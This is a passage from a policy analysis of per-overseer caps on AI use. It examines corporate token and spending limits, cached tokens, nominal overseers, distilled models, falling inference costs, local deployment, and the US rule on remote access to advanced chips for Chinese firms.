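Padding also makes token counts a worse measure of delegation. An agent that builds a program nobody will run makes thousands of small choices, but none of them affects a customer or needs an overseer. Outsiders can't tell how many of Meta's 60 trillion tokens were padding.

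### Spending limits per employee

The limits that followed are nearly all in dollars. Comparing them with a token cap requires a typical price per token. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) recorded 43 developers' everyday work with Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex. The 55 billion tokens in those recordings would have cost about $40,400 at list prices, or 73 cents per million. That average is far below the $5 per million that Anthropic charges for new input to its Opus models, because most of the tokens came from the cache.

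Uber limited the use of AI coding tools after it used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. The limit applies separately to each tool, so an engineer with two tools has twice the allowance, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Apple cut its limit for some engineers to $200 a day in October and plans to go as low as $25 for some teams. Accenture pays for $29 of Claude a month from central funds and charges the rest to project budgets, but denies that this is a firm limit, according to *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026). Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, talked to more than 50 companies and found that most had a cap but did not agree on the amount.

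| Company | Amount per employee | Approximate tokens per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | $29 a month before project budgets | 2 million |
| A US aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 a month | 16 million |
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each coding tool | 97 million per tool |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | 130 million |
| Apple | $25 to $200 a day | 34 million to 270 million |

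The token figures are based on 21 working days a month and Zhu and colleagues' average price. At that price, the 50 million tokens a day in the earlier example would cost about $37 a day, well within the range of limits that companies already impose.

These budgets cover tools that employees use themselves, and Uber's covers only coding agents. If a bank runs an agent that refuses loans, its tokens would probably appear on a company account rather than in anyone's personal allowance. A regulator who relied on employee budgets would therefore miss many of the decisions that a per-overseer cap is meant to cover. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), written for the software research programme DORA, suggests measuring tokens by team, application or use case. This would also let a regulator separate the tokens used for loan decisions from those used for email drafts.

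The limits mostly restrict a few heavy users. At the aerospace manufacturer, some of them spent their $250 in four days, while at many organisations most employees don't come close to the cap. Managers at the manufacturer also hoped that a small budget would discourage people from automating tasks that the managers thought people should do themselves, such as writing emails. Huang and colleagues report no other case in which a budget was partly meant to limit delegation, and they call the managers' view naive.

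Other firms treat high spending as a warning. At Shopify, if someone's spending spikes within a day, the company can cut off their access until they confirm the spending was intentional. Shopify told Orosz that this had caught runaway agents and revealed faults in its own systems. At a cybersecurity company, employees who exceed the limit talk to a manager and keep their access. Both responses take little effort and can be revised, so they suit a measure as crude as spending.

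### From high counts to low counts

The waste at Meta and Amazon shows that people change how they work once a count matters to them, but it is not evidence that a legal cap would fail in the same way. Leaderboards rewarded high counts, whereas a cap would reward low reported counts, so nobody would run agents on useless tasks. The spending limits give some idea of what people would do under a cap.

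Many companies moved to cheaper models. A travel-technology firm changed its default from Opus to Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and the aerospace manufacturer switched off Opus 4.8. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* reports that some firms have cut off access to certain models. Others use routers, programs that send only the hardest requests to the most expensive models, according to The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*.

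A cap on compute would probably have the same effect, but a cap on tokens would encourage shorter prompts and fewer steps. Some of these cuts would remove waste, but an agent also uses tokens to read the relevant files, run tests and have a second model check the result. A firm that cut those tokens first would make as many decisions as before but base each one on less evidence.

Employees also found tools that the budget didn't count. Some companies have a Microsoft subscription with unlimited use of a standard chatbot, and their employees drafted ideas there before using metered tokens on Claude or Codex. A firm under a legal cap could do something similar with open-weight models on its own computers.

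In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips running the affected training work on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so total use hardly changed. A limit on one model or one tool, like Uber's, allows this kind of substitution, so a cap on delegation would have to count everything an organisation runs.

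A company that sets a token budget also wants an accurate count, because it pays for the tokens. Under a legal cap, the company would benefit from a low count and would control many of the records.

### A day's tokens and a day's reading

Meta's average of 23.5 million tokens per worker per day is about 155 times what a person could read in eight hours. At 238 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading, a person would read about 114,000 words in that time, or some 150,000 tokens.

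Much of this gap comes from cached input, the history that a coding agent resends at every step. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of GitHub Copilot use by 3.2 million people. In the average turn, which is everything the agent does in response to one user message, the model received 582,500 tokens and wrote 4,000. Of the tokens it received, 545,300 came from the cache, so it newly processed only about 41,200 tokens, including those it wrote, or 7% of the total.

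Other records give different shares. For the coding tool Cursor, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* puts cached tokens at 90% of the total. In one company's use of Claude Code, 99.3% of input came from the cache, according to *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026). Meta's own share isn't public, but applying these figures to its average gives a range:

| Source of the cached share | New tokens per Meta worker per day | Multiple of a day's reading |
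|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 23.5 million | 155 |
| Cursor | 2.4 million | 16 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.7 million | 11 |
| Zhu and colleagues' 43 developers | 1.1 million | 7 |
| One company's use of Claude Code, input only | 165,000 | 1.1 |

Even the tokens that a model newly processes include repeats. Providers delete stored results after a while, so if a user takes a break, the model may have to process the old text again. Zhu and colleagues found that this reprocessing accounted for 3.8 times as many input tokens as new text did. That left only about 1.2% of all their tokens as new text. At Meta, the same share would be about 290,000 tokens per worker per day, or about twice what a person could read.

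Meta may have had a lower cached share than this. In a June memo, the company expected its internal AI use to cost billions of dollars in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*. At Zhu and colleagues' average price, 60 trillion tokens a month would cost only about $530 million a year, although growing use could also explain the difference. The average per person also includes thousands of people who barely used AI. Even 1.2% of the top user's tokens would be about 115 million a day, or 750 days' worth of reading.

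A regulator might set a cap at reading speed so that an overseer could at least read everything a system processes. What 150,000 tokens would permit depends on which ones count:

- If every token counts, the median Copilot turn, with 227,600 tokens of input, is already over the limit. The agent from the earlier example could make three decisions a day.
- If cached tokens don't count, a Copilot user could have between three and four average turns.
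- If only the tokens that the model writes count, the user could have about 38.

Such a cap would work better for simple classifiers. A classifier that reads 100 tokens per post could check 1,500 posts a day under it, compared with 500,000 under a cap of 50 million tokens. For coding agents, the cap would be close to a ban. It would also be unnecessary, because an engineer can often check a program by running it, without reading every file the agent opened. Reading every token wouldn't guarantee good oversight, since the overseer would have no time to think about what they read.

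### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes people who use agents far more than the average Meta employee did. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the person at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At 73 cents per million tokens, that would be roughly 800 million and 9.5 billion tokens a day, or 16 and 190 times the example cap of 50 million. The researchers may use more expensive models, in which case they use fewer tokens than this.

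Agent running time gives a different impression. The research organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. If that time were spread evenly over the working day, each person would have about three agents to watch, well below the ten or so that Davenport considers the limit. The actual distribution is probably very uneven. OpenAI says a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, including agents that other agents start.

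OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how the agents' tasks turned out. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. This is direct evidence that people were steering the agents, which a token count can't provide, but it doesn't show whether people checked the work when they didn't intervene.

High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens the agents wrote, and OpenAI says people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. A token count is a poor guide to this division of labour because a short plan can determine what millions of tokens of code are for.

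The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's spending rose from about $150 a day in July to roughly $600 by late August. A regulator who saw only the spending couldn't tell whether researchers had handed over more tasks, let agents run for longer or switched to a more expensive model.

### Nominal overseers

A firm can also comply with a per-overseer cap by naming more overseers. Meta's employees used about 2 trillion tokens a day, so a daily cap of 50 million tokens per overseer would have required 40,000 overseers. Meta could have met it by listing fewer than half of its employees as overseers, without changing what any of them did.

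The law would leave another loophole if it divided an organisation's total tokens by its number of overseers. Meta's top user could go on using 9.4 billion tokens a day as long as the firm listed about 190 overseers and the others used almost nothing. Such people would be easy to find, since most employees at many firms are far below their budgets. To prevent this, a regulator would have to assign every system to a particular overseer and apply the limit to each person separately.

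The law would also have to define what a real overseer needs, including the authority to see what a system is doing, stop it and reverse its decisions where possible, without asking permission from someone whose targets depend on the system. According to Meta's June memo, individual employees and teams couldn't see or control even their own token use. Someone in that position couldn't oversee much, even if they were listed as an overseer.

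Overseers also need time. Ankit Jain, founder of The Hangar, told LeadDev that tokens are cheap to generate but expensive for people to review. A law could therefore count hours of oversight instead of named overseers. If all 85,000 Meta employees spent half an hour a day on oversight, their time would equal that of about 5,300 full-time overseers. Each full-time equivalent would be responsible for 376 million tokens a day, more than seven times the cap. A firm could exaggerate the hours, but inspectors could check them against work schedules and review logs, and test the reviewers with planted errors.

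Liability would give overseers a reason to use their authority and time. People who could lose their jobs or be fined for a system's mistakes might refuse to take responsibility for 1,000 decisions a day, which could limit delegation more effectively than a token count. But a firm could also assign oversight to junior employees who can't refuse, and dismiss them when something goes wrong. To prevent this, the firm would have to remain liable too, and employees would need the right to refuse the role if they lacked the time or authority to do it.

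Supporters of a cap can reply that even a rough ratio forces a firm to name someone to oversee its AI. Where nobody currently answers for a system, inspectors and customers with complaints would then know whom to ask. However, a law could require a named overseer for every AI system without counting tokens. The ratio also requires a firm to name more people as its use of AI grows, but this restrains the firm only if each additional overseer takes up working hours or adds legal risk.

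## DeepSeek's distilled models and the falling cost of a decision

A firm that can't find more overseers can still fit more decisions under a cap if each decision takes less computation. One way to do this is distillation. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with six smaller models trained on R1's answers.

### How the small models learned from R1

DeepSeek trained its large model V3 with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded the correct ones. During this training, its score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced output that mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek made R1, which also learned from several thousand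 readable examples.

The distillation had three steps:

1. A partly trained version of R1 wrote several answers to each of a large set of questions.
2. DeepSeek kept the correct answers and discarded those that mixed languages or rambled. This left about 600,000 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of other work, such as writing and translation, and took some of them from V3's training data.
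3. DeepSeek trained existing open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to predict each next token of these samples.

The samples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for one pass takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in three days at 40% of peak speed. Training R1 took about 4,000 times as much compute. This comparison leaves out the original training of Qwen and Llama, which anyone could download for free.

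The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by reinforcement learning, and it reached only 47.0%, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). A small model that learns by trial and error can build only on the correct answers it happens to find, whereas the distilled model was trained on hundreds of thousands of solutions from a stronger one. The two largest distilled models also beat OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and coding, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Computers can check answers in these subjects, which made up three-quarters of the training samples, so the scores are weaker evidence of how well a distilled model would judge a loan application.

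### What the small models cost to run

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists most of the models' sizes. All six distilled models are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. R1, which has the same design as V3, uses only about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion parameters for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP per token | Decisions a day under a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP |
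|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2,700 |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1,400 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 3,100 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 7,100 |
| Distilled Llama | 8 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 12,500 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 14,300 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 3 × 10⁹ | 67,000 |

The last column assumes 50,000 tokens per decision, as in the earlier examples. The largest distilled model takes almost twice as much computation per token as R1. The 32-billion-parameter model takes only 14% less than R1, so a compute cap wouldn't give a firm much reason to switch to it. The main advantage of these two models is that they need less memory, since a machine that runs R1 has to hold all 700 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the 32-billion model has. But a firm whose decisions were simple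 enough for the smallest distilled model could make 25 times as many decisions under the same cap as it could with R1.

The number of AI agents also depends on which models they run on. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future, but only if they run on cheap models.

### Small and open-weight models in late 2026

R1 is now mainly of historical interest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They say the newer open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

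How far these models trail the frontier depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

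Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found a larger gap when it changed the tests in its Intelligence Index in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro had trailed the leader by 3 points in the previous version. In the new one it trailed by 12, scoring 46 to Claude Opus 5.5's 58. Moonshot hadn't yet released the model's weights. The best downloadable models scored 32, below the 36 of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first on one of the nine tests, which covers work in a computer terminal.

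A firm under a cap doesn't need the best model for most of its decisions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared models by the price of answering GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In November 2025, open-weight models were the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models made the fewest errors.

### Four causes of lower prices

The price of a decision is a product of four quantities:

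price = tokens per decision × FLOP per token × chip cost per FLOP × (price charged ÷ cost)

Smaller models use fewer FLOP per token. Better algorithms can do the same, or let a model reach its answer in fewer tokens. Better hardware lowers the chip cost per FLOP, and competition lowers the margin between price and cost. All four let a firm make more decisions under a spending cap, but only smaller models and better algorithms let it make more under a compute cap, because only they reduce the FLOP needed for a decision.

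Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by its price per token at the time. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell among the best-value models. Next, they looked at open-weight models alone, whose prices should stay close to the cost of the chips because any cloud company can offer them. Finally, they divided by the improvement in hardware, since the cost of the same hardware performance falls about 30% a year.

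| Annual fall in price for the same score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Algorithms and smaller models | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Multiplying the last three rows gives the first, apart from rounding. Gundlach and colleagues call the last row algorithmic progress, but their definition includes distillation and designs that use fewer active parameters, so their data can't be used to separate the effect of smaller models from that of better algorithms. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME.

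Threefold may be too high for FLOP, because the method starts from prices. If a provider writes software that keeps its chips busier, the price can fall even though each decision takes just as many FLOP. Chips have also improved at inference in ways that arithmetic speed doesn't measure, such as faster memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Under Gundlach and colleagues' method, that difference would count as algorithmic progress. Others think threefold is too low. The title of a forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a 60-fold rate. One commenter found a 16- to 26-fold fall in cost plausible but considered it an overestimate of algorithmic progress.

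*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. It reports that this price fell 13-fold a year overall. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

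Roodman and Bye warn against reading these figures as exact. In the comments on their article, one reader pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall. Another argued that the cost of finished work also includes retries, checks and a human's approval, and probably falls much more slowly. This affects a firm's costs but not the cap, which limits only what the AI uses.

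The price of a given level of performance can fall sharply within weeks. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published by Artificial Analysis in November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Sol performed on a par with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra was then eleven weeks old. At a rate of decline of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only to about 59% of its original level in that time.

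The price list alone could explain the result, so it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Sol needs only 15% of the computation. Sol's ordinary tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, and its cached tokens a tenth as much. If cached tokens made up half of Astra's bill, the same tokens would cost 15% as much at Sol's prices. OpenAI doesn't publish how many active parameters either model has, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lower price comes from a smaller model and how much from a lower margin.

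### How a fixed cap loosens

If a decision gets cheaper by the same factor every year, the number of equal decisions under a fixed cap grows by that factor:

decisions after t years = decisions today × (annual factor)ᵗ

| Type of cap | Annual factor | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 13 | 1,000 | 13,000 | 169,000 |
| FLOP | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Tokens, if each decision takes as many as before | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

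After two years, an overseer under the spending cap would be responsible for 169 times as many decisions as at the start, or about six every second of an eight-hour shift. Under the FLOP cap, the overseer would have a little over three seconds for each decision. Across the confidence interval for AIME, the FLOP cap would allow between 2 and 62 times the initial number of decisions.

The 13-fold rate is an average, and routine decisions probably get cheaper more slowly. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If models could already decide on refunds two years ago, a spending cap would allow at most about 22 times as many refund decisions two years from now. For a task that only the newest models can do, the cap could allow about 350 times as many decisions, assuming the rate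 slows steadily.

Lower prices and smaller models don't let a firm do more under a token cap, but a model that learns to use fewer tokens does. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used a third as many tokens on coding tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.5 times the price per token. A firm that switched could have done three times as much coding under a token cap, but only about 20% more under a spending cap. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises subscribers that they can get more done within their usage limits because the new models write fewer tokens.

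Tokens and cost can also move in opposite directions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a 31% lower cost per task for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol, although the newer model generated 10% to 30% more tokens.

### Longer reasoning tightens the same cap

All these calculations assume the decision stays the same, but firms also give AI harder work and let it think for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given score fell. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. A firm that always used the best model under a fixed spending cap might therefore go from 1,000 decisions a day to 111 after two years if the price rose 3-fold a year, or to 3 if it rose 18-fold.

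Distillation contributes to both trends, because the small models also learn to reason at length. R1's mathematics samples averaged about 6,100 tokens, its programming samples 7,400 and its general samples 1,400. A firm that switches from a 70-billion-parameter model that answers in 600 tokens to a distilled 7-billion-parameter model that writes 6,000 uses as much computation as before.

If efficiency and tokens per decision both tripled every year, a FLOP cap would allow the same number of decisions. But the two can grow at different rates, and a move from chatbots to agents can raise token use a thousandfold at once. A fixed cap would probably loosen for routine decisions, such as refunds, which stay the same while the models improve, and tighten for difficult ones. Overseers would have more and more refunds to answer for, while a firm that wanted its AI to examine a complicated loan application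 thoroughly would reach the cap.

A firm can also choose how much reasoning a model does. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, at a cost of $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, at $10.04. On a fixed budget, a firm could make about ten times as many decisions at the lowest setting, but they would be worse.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to divide the cap each year by the rate of progress. If that rate is threefold a year, a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP a day would fall to about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ after one year and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ after two. Firms could plan for this, and the regulator wouldn't need to inspect anyone's models.

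But the regulator would have to know in advance how fast efficiency would improve. If it improved only 1.4-fold a year, a cap that fell threefold a year would leave an overseer with about 220 decisions a day after two years instead of 1,000. If it improved 7.9-fold a year, the overseer would have about 6,900. The rate also differs between tasks. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

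A single schedule would be hardest on firms that can't change models quickly. The threefold gain comes from comparing each year's best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model in their GPQA Diamond data, the gain disappeared after they adjusted for hardware. A hospital that tested a model for a year and then used it for two more would have no gain, but its allowance would still shrink to a ninth.

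The regulator could instead measure the rate every year. It could keep a fixed set of typical decisions, such as refunds, loan applications and insurance claims, and record how much computation current models need to make them equally well. Statistical offices track consumer prices similarly, with a fixed basket of goods. Public benchmarks are poorly suited to this because models soon score near the maximum. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, the exam both price studies rely on, from its index for this reason. A set of real decisions would stay useful for longer. However, the regulator would need firms' records of how they make such decisions and how many tokens they use, and with those records it could simply count the decisions.

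### Weighting tokens by capability

A regulator could also charge more for a token from a capable model than for one from a weak model:

tokens charged = tokens used × weight of the model

This would make the most capable models less attractive than they are under a plain token cap. It would also reduce the need for a schedule, because better models would have higher weights.

The regulator would need a measure of capability, and existing measures are too unstable for a legal limit. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index in early September and 57 after the October revision, although the model hadn't changed. Weighting tokens in proportion to the score would have raised every Astra customer's token allowance by 7%. Opus 5.5 would need separate weights for low and high effort. One number also can't represent every skill. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points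 higher than its predecessor overall but 3 points lower on coding agents.

A small model that a bank has trained on its own past decisions might score badly on any general test and still judge loans well. Weighting by capability would give it a low weight, so the bank could run it far more often. A simple classifier would have the lowest weight of all. Weighting by capability might help against dangerous models, but it is counterproductive as a limit on the number of decisions, because the limit is loosest for the models that make the most decisions.

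### Charging for the teacher

A third possibility is to count some of the teacher's computation whenever someone uses a distilled model. Aguirre would add the teacher's training computation to the student's total, but a per-overseer cap requires a figure for each token. Someone would therefore have to divide the training computation among all the tokens the student will ever process.

The smallest distilled model needs 3 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, and training R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the distilled model processed 10¹⁵ tokens over its lifetime, spreading R1's training compute across them would add 3.5 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. That would cut the decisions possible under a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP from 67,000 a day to about 31,000. With 10¹⁴ tokens, the added compute per token would be ten times as high, and the cap would allow about 5,300 decisions a day. Nobody knows the lifetime total for an open-weight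 model, and R1's training compute would have to be divided among its six distilled models.

The regulator could avoid this division by counting each student's tokens at its teacher's FLOP per token. The smallest distilled model would then get R1's allowance of 2,700 decisions a day. The rule would hardly change the 32-billion-parameter model's allowance, but it would undercount the 70-billion-parameter model's computation unless the law set the model's actual FLOP per token as a minimum.

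Either way of counting the teacher's compute requires a record of which models were trained on which models' outputs. Such a record would be hard to keep, because anyone with access to a model can collect its text for distillation, and a developer can mix the outputs of several teachers or distil a student again. Even R1's samples included material from V3. With a complete record, the teacher's compute would still have little to do with delegation, because a distilled model that refuses a customer a refund has made one decision, whatever the size of its teacher.

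### Models on home and office machines

All these remedies assume that someone can see how much a firm uses. A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computer leaves no record with any cloud provider.

Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures of performance. Epoch AI doesn't seem to have updated that estimate in 2026. A company with a larger server can run the biggest models whose weights are public, which are probably three to seven months behind, going by Raschka's and Barry's figures, though the October index suggests a wider gap on the hardest scientific work.

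The difference comes from memory requirements. Models run at home are commonly compressed to half a byte per parameter. At that level of compression, the 32-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. A model as large as R1 would need about 350 gigabytes, which takes several data-centre chips or a machine built for the purpose.

A single card averaging 10¹³ FLOP/s on a model with 7 billion parameters could process about 62 million tokens a day, enough for more than 1,200 decisions of 50,000 tokens each. That exceeds the example token cap for one overseer but uses less than a tenth of the example compute cap. A small firm could therefore stay within a compute cap even if it reported everything.

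With a lag of about a year, a cap that relied on cloud records would mainly restrict tasks that AI has only recently learned to do. A firm could move older tasks, such as sorting complaints or approving routine refunds, to a machine in the office. Many firms wouldn't bother today, because cloud providers serve many customers on the same chips and can charge less than an office machine costs to own and maintain. Much of the use of open-weight models already takes place in the cloud. Cloutier and colleagues report that the hosting company Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API handled in March 2026. A cap that counted only cloud tokens would give Fireworks' customers a new reason to buy their own chips.

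## The US rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies

Small models can run in a firm's own office, but a firm that needs hundreds of data-centre chips usually has to rent them or buy them from an exporter. The US government uses this dependence to control who gets computing power. Since 19 November 2026, a federal rule has limited how much computing power data centres abroad may supply to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule is probably the closest thing in force to a legal limit on compute per customer, though its purpose is national security and it has nothing to do with delegation.

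### What needs a licence

The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. Under its new section, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives a restricted company access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The Bureau decides on applications case by case.

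A company is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a country on the US arms-embargo list. That list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This test therefore restricts the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, but not the Beijing office of a US company.

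In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out, so an exporter can't escape the rule by not asking who a data centre's customers are. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving restricted companies on this scale after it has received the chips. Data centres that were already serving them on this scale before the rule have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

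The Bureau calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. Exporters already needed a licence to send such chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was based, but the same company could rent the chips in Malaysia without one. The Bureau argues that rented chips can also train and run models for weapons development or cyber-espionage.

### The threshold in chips

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12,000,000 total processing performance, or TPP. This unit rates a chip's peak speed and adjusts for the precision of the numbers it works with:

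TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number has half as many bits, so its TPP stays about the same. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

Together, 760 H100s can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, three-quarters of the speed at which Aguirre would require companies to report. At 40% of peak speed, they could perform the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about four and a half months. A Chinese company just below the threshold could still train a model that was among the world's best in early 2025, but it would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

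### Capacity instead of use

TPP describes what chips could do, not what they did. The threshold is the same whether the customer trains a model, makes decisions or leaves the chips idle. If 760 H100s run at a tenth of their peak speed, the earlier examples give these results:

| What the chips do | FLOP per decision | Decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model | None made | 0 |
| Fix software problems | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 8,100 |
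| Make 50,000-token decisions with 100 billion active parameters | 10¹⁶ | 650,000 |
| Make 50,000-token decisions with 5 billion active parameters | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 13 million |
| Check posts with a small classifier | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 320 billion |

TPP also doesn't account for how long the chips are rented. On the face of it, a customer who rents 800 H100s for four hours exceeds the threshold, while one who rents 700 for a year stays below it and gets about 1,900 times as much computing. It doesn't account for memory either. Nvidia's H200 has almost the same rating as the H100, but it reads from memory about 1.4 times as fast and so can generate more tokens.

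Capacity is much easier to verify than use. An inspector can count the chips in a building, look up their ratings and compare the result with purchase records and rental contracts. The inspector doesn't need to know how busy the chips were, how the model splits text into tokens or what the customer asked it. Capacity is also known before any work begins, so a provider can refuse a contract that would exceed the limit.

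This works best when a customer rents whole chips. The rule also covers indirect access, and a Chinese firm's TPP is harder to determine when the firm only buys tokens from a model that serves thousands of other customers on the same chips. A provider could split the chips' rating among customers according to their share of the work, but it would still have to measure each customer's use.

The rule's one exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. They don't need a licence because the Bureau thinks they don't pose the same threat to national security. If the rule were used to limit delegation to AI, this exception would be very large. A recommender that showed 100 posts a day to each of a billion users would make 100 billion choices a day. The exception also removes part of the advantage of measuring capacity,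 because the provider would have to examine the work to find out whether a company that rented chips for recommendations was using them at night to train a language model.

### Adding up data centres

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 300 H100s at each of three sites to the same Chinese company. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the operator needs a licence.

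Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for restricted customers from the rest. It also advises the industry to comment on the threshold and on how the sites are added together. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

It is unclear whether the threshold applies to customers' combined use or to each customer's use separately. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power for "companies" with headquarters in the restricted countries, while Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) refers to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in one data centre, the operator exceeds the threshold on the first reading but not on the second. The second reading would be the better model for a cap per overseer, because it gives each customer a separate limit.

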